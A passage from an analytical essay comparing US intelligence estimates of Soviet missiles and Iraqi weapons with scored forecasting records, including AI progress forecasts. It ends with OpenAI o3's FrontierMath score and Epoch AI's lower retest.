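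Soviet boasting slowed US analysts down. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts reviewed the claim that June and, according to Parkinson and Potter, accepted it as fact. The claim was false, but they had some reason to believe it, because the agencies had noted in December 1957 that past Soviet statements of this kind generally reflected real performance or assured capability.

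In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts, chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, re-examined the evidence. The previous November it had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July, but there had been 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still allowed for a force of up to 400 or 500 missiles by late 1962. The shortfall in tests had changed the experts' view of the programme's pace much more than their view of the force's eventual size.

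The next main estimate, issued in February 1960, was the first to count missiles on launchers, since a missile in a warehouse is no immediate threat. Its range for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 launchers, with the low end assuming one factory and the high end two. The Air Force's figure of 185 was within that range, but for mid-1963 it forecast 640, while the other agencies forecast 350 to 450. Its forecast was higher because it believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and would keep building until they had it.

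Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do and not only what they could do. The change was sensible, but the agencies had little evidence of intentions either. In another estimate from this period, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they treated as crucial the question of whether Soviet leaders might think a rapid build-up in 1961 could give them enough of an advantage to impose their will. The agencies were reasoning from what a missile force would be good for, as they had reasoned about bombers when they arrived at 500.

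In August 1960 the US intelligence agencies could not agree on how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would have, so their estimate included three different forecasts and 36 dissenting footnotes. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the forecasts for mid-1961 as 150 launchers from the CIA, 200 from the Air Force and 50 from the Army and Navy. (Kaplan places the low Army and Navy figures in the February estimate.) All three forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and even the lowest was more than twelve times the actual number.

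| Estimate | Main or CIA figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| August 1958 | up to 500, or by 1962 | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | disputed the forecast | no separate figure |
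| Later count | 4 | | |

The first two rows count missiles and the others count launchers. The September figure describes strength at that date.

### What the satellites found

Until 1960 the best pictures of Soviet territory came from the U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters. It photographed the test ranges but missed most of the places where missiles might be. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, and they ended for good when the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August, the first successful mission of the CORONA satellite programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

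Even then the question took a year to settle, because analysts were trying to show that something wasn't there. One photograph can prove that a launch site exists, but ruling out others requires looking everywhere they could be. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites. An interagency group reviewed about 95 of them in 1960 and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, with four more considered possible. The Air Force replied, correctly, that the cameras had not yet covered enough ground, but this would have been true almost regardless of what the Soviets were doing.

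Roland Inlow of the CIA used a better test that did not need complete coverage. He asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in large numbers, and worked out that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. American intelligence should have picked up traces of a project that size, but his team found none.

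Other evidence arrived in the following months. A new type of Soviet ICBM blew up on its launch pad in October 1960, and once analysts had pieced the accident together, they realised that a replacement for the first model was already on its way. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's missile force was mostly bluff. Yet in June the agencies still could not decide whether they lacked confirmed sites because the Soviets were hiding them well or because there were very few.

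By September 1961, photographs had settled the question of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25. The Soviets had decided against deploying their first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. The missile worked, but it was enormous and its super-cooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so they waited for a better model. According to a 1961 memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, the old estimate was based on the belief that the Soviets were steadily deploying first-generation missiles. The agencies had seen testing continue and assumed that deployment would follow.

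The forecasts improved a great deal once satellites were overhead. The 1963 estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, gives 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964. According to Garthoff, the true number levelled off at 209.

### Service interests and worst cases

From 1960 on, the order of the agencies' estimates of Soviet missiles matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for the same money, gave the lowest. The CIA, which had no weapons to buy, was in between.

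The Air Force also handled its evidence like an interested party, keeping its list of suspected launch sites from the other agencies until an interagency committee formally asked for it. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, went further than Air Force headquarters and gave briefings on missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs cannot lower an estimate if empty fields and monasteries both count as evidence of missiles.

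But interests don't explain everything. In 1957, when the forecasts were at their worst, the Army and Navy had as much reason to want a low number as they did three years later, yet they recorded no lower estimate. State Department intelligence had no stake in missile spending, but its estimate was nearly as high as the Air Force's. The CIA also had an interest. Kaplan points out that its analysts were eager to break into military estimates, and showing that the Air Force was wrong was a good way to do it.

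An estimate close to the truth did not prove good judgement either. The head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. He had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and could not imagine the Soviets repeating what he and his colleagues had done. He would probably have given a low estimate of Soviet missiles whatever the evidence, and in this case a low estimate was the best available.

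Most of the estimators also thought that underestimating was worse than overestimating, because an underestimate could lose a war while an overestimate would only waste money on defence. They therefore leaned towards the worst plausible case. Garthoff objects that this treated Soviet plans as fixed, when the Soviets might respond to an American build-up with one of their own. Leaning towards the worst case also mixes a decision about risk into what should be a description of the facts. A president may well want to prepare for 500 missiles when the best guess is 50, but he can only make that choice if someone tells him the best guess.

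Analysts further from the evidence had even less chance of noticing. RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested its conclusions against Soviet attacks with as few as 150 missiles and thought this was generous. Its staff saw mainly Air Force figures and did not know that other agencies were predicting 50. *Are you really in a race?*, a warning to people who fear falling behind in AI, is based on the later regret of Daniel Ellsberg, who was one of RAND's staff.

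The agencies did not always overestimate Soviet strength. Garthoff lists several underestimates from the 1950s, including those of Soviet ground forces, medium bombers and uranium production. The bias toward overestimation was strongest for weapons that could reach the United States and whose numbers nobody could count. In a June 1961 annex on its methods, CIA (1961) similarly distinguished estimates of current bomber strength, which rested on plentiful production data, from estimates of missile strength, which relied much more on indirect evidence and ideas about how the Soviet military thought.

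### The British estimates

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which draws up the government's agreed assessments, estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than the Americans did between 1957 and 1961. Both worked from very similar raw intelligence, perhaps the same material, so most of the difference must have come from what the analysts assumed about Soviet aims and about how quickly the Soviets would turn a tested missile into a deployed force.

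However, the JIC did poorly for most of the period on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain but not America. The Americans did better on those, and the new evidence of September 1961 strongly supported their existing figure for medium-range missiles. So the British assumptions happened to suit one type of missile and not the other, and Britain's successes were not simply due to better analysts or a more sensible attitude to the Soviet Union. Both countries were also slow to revise their assessments.

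The comparison weakens a purely budgetary explanation of the missile gap, because it shows how much estimates based on the same evidence could vary with the assumptions. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the US Air Force had more to gain from a large Soviet ICBM force than anyone in London did.

### Honest error or self-interest?

Jonathan Renshon's *Assessing Capabilities in International Politics* (2009) treats the missile gap as a case of biased overestimation and looks for the cause in the estimators' psychology. On a psychological account, analysts who already believe that an enemy is building a huge force will read ambiguous evidence as confirmation and change their minds too slowly, without meaning to deceive anyone. An institutional account would instead say that an agency gives the figure that helps its budget, whether or not its officers believe it.

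Several facts fit the psychological account better. The figure of 500 remained in use after the bomber estimate it came from was discredited. The CIA's sceptics, who had just proved the Air Force wrong about bombers, still took for granted that the Soviets wanted a force of that size. The State Department's estimates were also too high, although it had no budget at stake.

The institutional account explains the disagreements better. Bird and Bird write that the services' positions reflected their conviction that forecasts of Soviet weapons would affect their share of American defence spending. Air Force and Navy officers saw much the same evidence and had lived through the same Cold War, but in August 1960 the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was four times the Navy's. A general human tendency to see what one expects can't explain why the services expected such different things, or why their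 expectations matched their budgetary interests so closely.

Shared beliefs explain why every agency's estimate was too high, while institutional interests explain much of the difference between the estimates. The two explanations overlap somewhat, because an officer who spends his career in a bomber force may sincerely come to believe whatever makes bombers necessary. Since every estimate was too high, an outsider could not have found the truth by averaging them. The true number was four, while the estimates of 50, 150 and 200 average 133.

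### Iraq before 1991

In Iraq, American agencies first made the opposite error. In 1990 they knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but thought it was still years away from having any. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American bombing list included two nuclear sites. The Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), the US Air Force's official study, reports that UN inspectors later uncovered more than twenty.

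Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods at once. One used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, and Western analysts weren't looking for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected Iraq regularly before the war, but only the places and materials Iraq had declared. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors regularly visited.

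After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks driving off with the magnet equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September another team found weapon design documents in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to hand them over, Iraqi forces kept the team in a car park for four days. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for longer, and admitted its full extent only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

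### The October 2002 estimate

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. In the autumn of 2002, with Congress about to vote on war, the US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, that it had probably stockpiled 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Most of the agencies believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

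The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart it had decayed since. Iraq had also secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Searchers found some old chemical shells but no stockpile. The estimate was right about one thing, that Iraq was developing missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam hoped to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

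The evidence had been thin. The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for uranium centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew far more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and they were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement as a whole. Much of the biological case came from a single defector, codenamed Curveball, who fabricated his claims.

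The Silberman–Robb commission (2005), a presidential inquiry, found that analysts had reported more activity at suspected Iraqi chemical sites partly because American satellites had started photographing those sites more often. Anyone who tracks a trend from outside risks the same measurement error.

### Did the first error cause the second?

Two of the official inquiries thought that having underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War contributed to the later overestimate. The Silberman–Robb commission wrote that the discoveries of 1991 had shaken analysts and left them determined not to repeat the mistake. In Britain, the Butler review (2004) found that assessments tended to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors. The National Intelligence Estimate supports this reading. It stated that US intelligence was probably seeing only part of Iraq's efforts, and cited what inspectors had found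 after the Gulf War as proof of how much Iraq could hide.

After 1991, when analysts found no evidence of weapons in Iraq, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. This resembles Milgrom's advice to assume the worst about anything a seller conceals. That advice works when a seller with good news can prove it and wants to. Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret and kept poor records, which made proof difficult, and Saddam did not want Iran to know how weak he was. Unlike Khrushchev, who had claimed missiles he did not have, Saddam denied having weapons, but in a way that left people doubting him.

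The timing is the best evidence against the overcorrection theory. If the shock of 1991 had driven the nuclear estimate, the estimate should have been high throughout the 1990s. But in December 2000 the agencies still judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. They changed their minds after the aluminium tubes turned up in 2001. The dissents also count against the theory, because analysts at the Energy and State departments had also been surprised in 1991 and didn't draw the same conclusion from the tubes.

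The inquiries also found more ordinary failures. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) described analysts basing new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, so that a guess in one report was treated as fact in the next. It also blamed groupthink.

Robert Jervis (2006), in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, argues that the inquiries judged the agencies' reasoning by its result. Iraq had built such weapons before, used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and put up with years of sanctions that it could apparently have ended by cooperating, so it was reasonable to infer that it was hiding something. He thinks better analysis would have made the agencies much less certain but probably would not have led them to say that Iraq had no weapons. He also doubts that political pressure was the main cause of the error, because the intelligence services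 of countries that opposed the war believed much the same thing.

Jervis's argument is more persuasive as a defence of the starting assumption than of the final estimate. Events before 1991 were a good reason to take an Iraqi weapons programme seriously, but no reason to believe Curveball or overrule the government's own centrifuge experts. The earlier error probably made analysts more suspicious, and careless handling of a few pieces of evidence then turned that suspicion into near certainty.

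### What ended each error

Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because they let analysts count launch sites instead of inferring their number from factories. ICBM bases in 1961 were well suited to satellite detection because they were large, took a long time to build and had to be near a railway, the only way to transport the missiles. Photographs clear enough to identify Plesetsk, the first operational base, also showed that suspected sites elsewhere were not ICBM bases.

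Satellites were much less useful in Iraq, where analysts needed to know what was inside ordinary buildings and lorries, and they made the error worse. Inspectors were able to correct it. They returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that the aluminium tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The US and British governments weren't convinced; the IAEA had previously missed a secret programme at a site it was inspecting. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group then needed more than a year to establish that the stockpiles did not exist, even with free access to the country and many of Iraq's weapons scientists available for questioning.

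## The scored records of intelligence analysts and AI forecasters

The missile gap and Iraq are famous because the estimates were badly wrong and the errors had serious consequences. Governments rarely hold an inquiry into an estimate that turned out right, so anyone who learns about intelligence from inquiries will think the agencies are worse than they are. To find out how often they err, and in which direction, someone has to collect many estimates and score all of them. Several researchers have done this for nuclear programmes and political events, but the scored record for AI is much shorter.

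### Estimates of nuclear programmes

Alexander Bollfrass spent several years in government archives comparing how well American, British and German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, he reports that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European services were wrong about half the time. When agencies were wrong, they usually thought a programme was less advanced than it was. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, though he calls the 2003 error about Iraq a major exception.

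That article doesn't explain how he decided that an estimate was correct, but his journal article on India and Argentina, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, shows his method. He included an estimate only if a government body had issued it collectively, it analysed how close a country was to having nuclear weapons, and it went to senior decision-makers. These criteria exclude most day-to-day reporting. He then compared each estimate with what historians now believe about the programme and gave a verdict in prose.

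Some predictions could have been scored as either right or wrong. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later. Bollfrass says the prediction was literally correct, but that the committee was wrong to think India unlikely to use its option. West Germany's intelligence service included so little analysis in its reports on India that it had few chances to be wrong.

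A score above 90% may also reflect easy questions. Most countries weren't building a bomb, and if 19 in 20 had no weapons programme, an agency that always said "no programme" would be right 95% of the time. The continental services' poor record is some evidence that the questions weren't that easy, provided those services were answering similar ones.

Governments also choose which old estimates to declassify. In the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, Bollfrass writes that the British record on Israel becomes patchy after 1973, and he suspects that most of the report titles the censors blacked out concern Israel. Israel was a difficult case for everyone, and the United States discovered the secret nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, more than five years after Israel had committed itself to the programme. If the missing British estimates were as poor, the surviving record makes the agencies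 look more accurate than they were.

### Counts that point the other way

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery found more overestimates than Bollfrass did. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery examined American analyses of 16 countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and concluded that the United States had overestimated nine of them. Bollfrass's journal article cites later work by Montgomery and Adam Mount as evidence of a trend towards overestimation, with some underestimates.

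The two researchers count different things. Suppose an agency issues 30 estimates of one country, 27 of them right and three too high. The agency was right 90% of the time if each estimate counts separately, but it has one overestimate and no successes if the country counts as a single case. Montgomery also looked only at countries under suspicion, which excludes all the easy cases where an agency correctly concluded that nothing was going on.

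His explanation was that estimates followed policy. American warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened, and analysts declared that the country had a uranium enrichment programme. Koch reported in 2010 that Montgomery doubted this. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that its engineers said had 2,000 centrifuges. The visit doesn't prove that the earlier warnings had the right dates or scale, but it shows how a scorer's verdict can become outdated when the country being assessed still holds the evidence.

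In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) applied a stricter method to nearly 200 judgements by US intelligence agencies, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons. Miller counted a judgement as correct if the agencies put the odds of an event above 50% and it happened in the stated period, or below 50% and it didn't. Miller left out about a fifth of the judgements because they used words like "could" or "might", which no outcome can contradict.

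Close to 80% of the judgements were correct overall, but accuracy changed a lot over time. The table uses figures from Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, and the error counts are calculated from its percentages.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that could be scored | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 (49%) | 135 (87%) |
| Wrongly predicted that a country would seek weapons | 18 | 8 |
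| Wrongly predicted that it would not | 4 | 13 |

In the late 1950s, the period of the missile gap, the agencies mostly overestimated. In the 1960s they made fewer mistakes, 13 of them underestimates and 8 overestimates. Bollfrass and Montgomery may therefore disagree partly because of dates, since Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio starts in the 1960s and leaves out some of the worst overestimates. But 13 to 8 is still far below ten to one. It is also weak evidence of bias, because the agencies were by then predicting "no" about twice as often as "yes" and so had more chances to underestimate. Their "no" predictions were wrong 12% of the time, compared with 16% for "yes".

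Bollfrass's two case studies don't come close to a ten-to-one ratio either. He marks at least five estimates from the 1960s and 1970s as exaggerating how quickly India could test a device or build an arsenal. The errors in the other direction are the failure to foresee India's 1974 test and the failure to report Argentina's secret enrichment plant before Argentina announced it. The ratio must come largely from other countries.

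Miller concludes that the Americans improved so quickly because they learned from their early failures, mainly by ruling out other explanations. Satellites arrived at about the right time, but they photographed places like China and India, while the estimates that improved were mostly of American allies in Europe and Japan. Vaguer language doesn't explain the improvement either, since it was slightly more common in the 1950s. Nor did the agencies simply become more reluctant to predict a bomb. That would have raised the share of missed programmes among their "no" predictions, but these improved too, from 64% correct to 88%. Learning remains the best explanation, though ruling out alternatives is weaker evidence than seeing analysts change their methods.

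### Do inspections make estimates better?

Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence estimates. He thinks inspectors help even if they only check the accounts at declared sites, because their presence makes secret work harder to hide. The Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others*, a summary of his dissertation, lists programmes without international safeguards among those that agencies found especially difficult to assess. Safeguards are the inspections and record-keeping meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

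The archives show that British analysts followed inspection reports on individual Indian sites after India's 1974 nuclear test. They also show that IAEA officials were the first foreigners to visit Argentina's enrichment plant after the government revealed it. At the time, American intelligence couldn't independently confirm that Argentina was able to enrich uranium.

But countries choose whether to accept inspections. A government that plans to build a bomb has good reason to refuse them, so the countries that accept will mostly have nothing to hide. An agency that reports "no weapons programme" in such a country will usually be right, even if it learns nothing from the inspectors. Bollfrass recognises this sorting effect and treats it as useful, since analysts can learn from a refusal where to look. But because of this effect, the correlation can't show how much the inspections themselves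 added to the agencies' accuracy.

Agreements can also mislead analysts. American, British and German analysts assumed that India would not use material from foreign-supplied reactors for an explosion, because it had promised not to. But India had openly warned that it considered an underground "peaceful" explosion to be within the rules. A British assessment noted that India might evade the safeguards at its Canadian reactors, but the British cut that sentence before sharing the assessment with their allies.

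A better test would follow one country whose inspections became stricter while its intentions stayed the same. Iraq after the Gulf War comes fairly close, since inspectors with wider powers found in months what intelligence agencies had missed for years. But Iraq had just lost a war and had not volunteered for inspections. An AI company that invites outside assessors is more like a government that accepts inspections by choice, so accurate estimates of its models wouldn't prove that the assessors made the estimates accurate.

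### Probabilities and the Canadian record

Counting right and wrong answers gives a 55% forecast the same credit as a 95% forecast. The Brier score avoids this by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

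On this measure, the American nuclear estimates of 1957–58 were very poor. They scored 0.520 for the countries that the agencies had singled out as targets. A forecaster who knew only how often such countries sought weapons in those years, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.243. In 1960–66 the agencies scored 0.065, while the same method would have scored 0.230.

A Brier score can't reveal bias, because it penalises forecasts that are too high and too low equally. Calibration can reveal more. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, so that those given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In 1957–58 the agencies said 14 times that a country was certain to seek nuclear weapons, and they were right six times.

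David Mandel and Alan Barnes carried out the best-known calibration study of working analysts. They scored 1,514 forecasts that Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In one example Mandel gives in Policy Options, analysts judged it very unlikely (one chance in ten) that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

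According to Mandel and Barnes's abstract, reprinted in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), the analysts' forecasts were well calibrated and did well at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Most of the remaining error was underconfidence, meaning the analysts gave probabilities too close to 50%. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of the error afterwards by mathematically moving the probabilities further from 50%.

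An underconfident analyst gives too low a probability that a country has a weapon when the analyst thinks it probably does, and too high a probability when the analyst thinks it probably doesn't. The underconfidence in the Canadian result therefore doesn't show that analysts tend to underrate other countries' capabilities.

It may not carry over to long-range estimates either. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, and that more than half had nearly perfect scores of 0 or 0.01. They suspect that many of the questions were easy. Experts in Tetlock's earlier research did much worse, but they were often forecasting five or more years ahead and didn't have to answer for their mistakes. The missile estimates were more like those forecasts.

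*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds the opposite fault, overconfidence. Both results can be right. The Canadian forecasts went to government leaders under an agency's name, and their writers could expect trouble if they overstated their certainty. The officials in the 2025 study answered for themselves, so they had less reason for caution, and not all of them were analysts.

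The conflict matters for anyone trying to correct a bias. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that agencies' training for analysts targets overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. If the analysts are already too cautious, this training makes their forecasts worse. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, so most can't tell whether the training has made them worse.

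### American analysts against markets and outsiders

US intelligence agencies once ran a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts traded on whether events would happen and the prices served as probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 ordinary intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.188 against 0.252 for the reports.

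Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data from those five readers. Each had given a personal forecast before reading the report, which seems to have influenced how they interpreted it. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five, so the study may have measured the readers' accuracy as much as that of the reports.

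The readers' personal forecasts scored 0.194, about as good as the market, although each reader had worked alone. After they read the reports and any later information, their forecasts scored 0.150. That improvement on the market could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the reports were useless. Mandel also found that both the personal forecasts and those attributed to the reports tended to overstate the chance that events would happen.

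People without security clearances have also competed with the professionals. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) describes a tournament in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. A research agency of the American intelligence community funded it. The best forecasters kept performing well from one period to the next, and they tended to be intelligent, open-minded and politically well informed. Training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy.

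Tetlock and Mellers, whose group won the tournament, write that its best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods. They also repeat a claim from a Washington Post column that methods from the tournament beat the intelligence community's own forecasts. The column described a comparison whose details were not public, so the claim deserves less weight than the scored studies.

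So outsiders can match professionals who have access to secrets, at least on questions such as whether a government will fall by June. Much of the evidence on those questions is public, and so is the outcome. But when a company keeps a model in-house, little of the evidence about its capabilities is public, and outsiders can't check their estimates against what the model can actually do.

### The record of AI forecasters

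The best scored record of forecasts about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that ran a tournament between June and October 2022. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares some of their forecasts with what happened. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

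| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Their median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% forecast has a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

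The four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of bias than four independent misses would be, because all of them depended on how fast language models would get better at exam questions. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong. The experts also gave the QuALITY outcome a 43.5% probability, so that forecast was hardly a failure.

Developer-held evidence probably explains some of the error. OpenAI stated in GPT-4's system card, the safety report released with the model, that training finished in August 2022. The tournament was still running then, but outsiders didn't see GPT-4's MMLU score until March 2023. At 86.4%, it was well above any score that was public when they made their forecasts. Someone at OpenAI could have used GPT-4's results to forecast MMLU progress. Developer-held evidence can't explain the missed Olympiad forecast, because no company had a model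 anywhere near gold-medal standard in 2022.

Longer-range forecasts are harder to score because most of their dates haven't arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, concludes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration. It also finds that forecasters keep moving their dates earlier. In two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

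If forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, their previous dates were probably too late, at least by their own later judgement. Dates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. These sources aren't fully independent, since forecasters read each other's work and react to the same product launches. The survey dates are also very imprecise. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole revision.

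No one seems to have published a scored comparison of forecasts by AI developers' staff and by outsiders on the same questions. The staff would have an advantage on questions about unreleased models, but optimism about their own work or shares in the company might bias their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues mention that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, but those forecasts can't be scored yet. They also find that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, so access alone evidently doesn't settle such questions. To measure what access adds, someone could collect forecasts from staff and outsiders on the same day and keep them sealed until the results came in.

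### How far the two records can be compared

The scored records lean in different directions, so they don't show that outsiders generally underrate what they can't see. Bollfrass's count since the 1960s and the 2022 AI tournament both lean towards underestimation. But the American nuclear estimates of 1957–58 leaned heavily towards overestimation, as did the forecasts in Mandel's reanalysis, and Montgomery's count by country also favours overestimates.

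The errors also differ in kind. A nuclear estimate is often about something that already exists, such as a hidden reactor. When an analyst misses it, the government that owns the reactor has information the analyst lacks. Forecasters in the AI tournament were predicting the future, which the developers didn't know either, apart from whatever they had already trained. A forecaster who fails to predict a gold medal three years ahead may just have expected slower progress.

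Scorers judge nuclear estimates against reactors, tests and weapons, but they judged the AI forecasts mostly against benchmark scores. Leaked test problems can inflate those scores and make forecasters' underestimates look larger than they were. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of such leaks in many widely used benchmarks. Leaks can't explain the Olympiad result, because the problems were new. Neither company had released the model it used, though, so outsiders could check the proofs but not rerun the attempt.

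Even an honest benchmark score measures something narrower than usefulness at work or the ability to cause harm. Naam's comparison of time-horizon forecasts with OpenAI's usage data suggested that forecasters expected too much of models on real work. People can therefore underestimate the next model's benchmark score and overestimate its practical effect. The 2022 tournament is a reason to raise forecasts of benchmark scores, but it doesn't show how much to raise estimates of what a model could do in a cyberattack.

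## OpenAI's o3 scores and what outside retests found

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Within days, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested the model and found that it solved about 10%.

### The December claim

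FrontierMath was a month old when OpenAI announced o3's score, and until then the best models had scored about 2%. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) describes the benchmark as about 300 original problems that Epoch AI collected with help from more than 60 mathematicians. About a quarter are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need a graduate education, and the hardest quarter come from current research. A model could therefore score 25% without solving any of the research problems. Even so, Epoch AI's director said o3's result was far better than his team had expected so soon.

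OpenAI acknowledged that the score had taken a lot of computing. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, a senior research executive at the company, attributed it to "aggressive test-time compute". Test-time compute is the calculation a model does while answering, rather than during training. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure for o3, which roughly matched Epoch AI's later result.

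### Four explanations for the gap

Epoch AI explained the difference by suggesting that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems (quoted in gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers*, 2025). The model had also changed.

The change of model is the best documented of these. OpenAI confirmed it to ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested the December version on its own puzzles. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the version on sale for speed and everyday use. The reduction in computing for customers is also well documented. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI indicated the product did not offer the level of computing the December model had. None of these statements gives the amount of computing OpenAI used on FrontierMath or the number of points either change accounted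 for.

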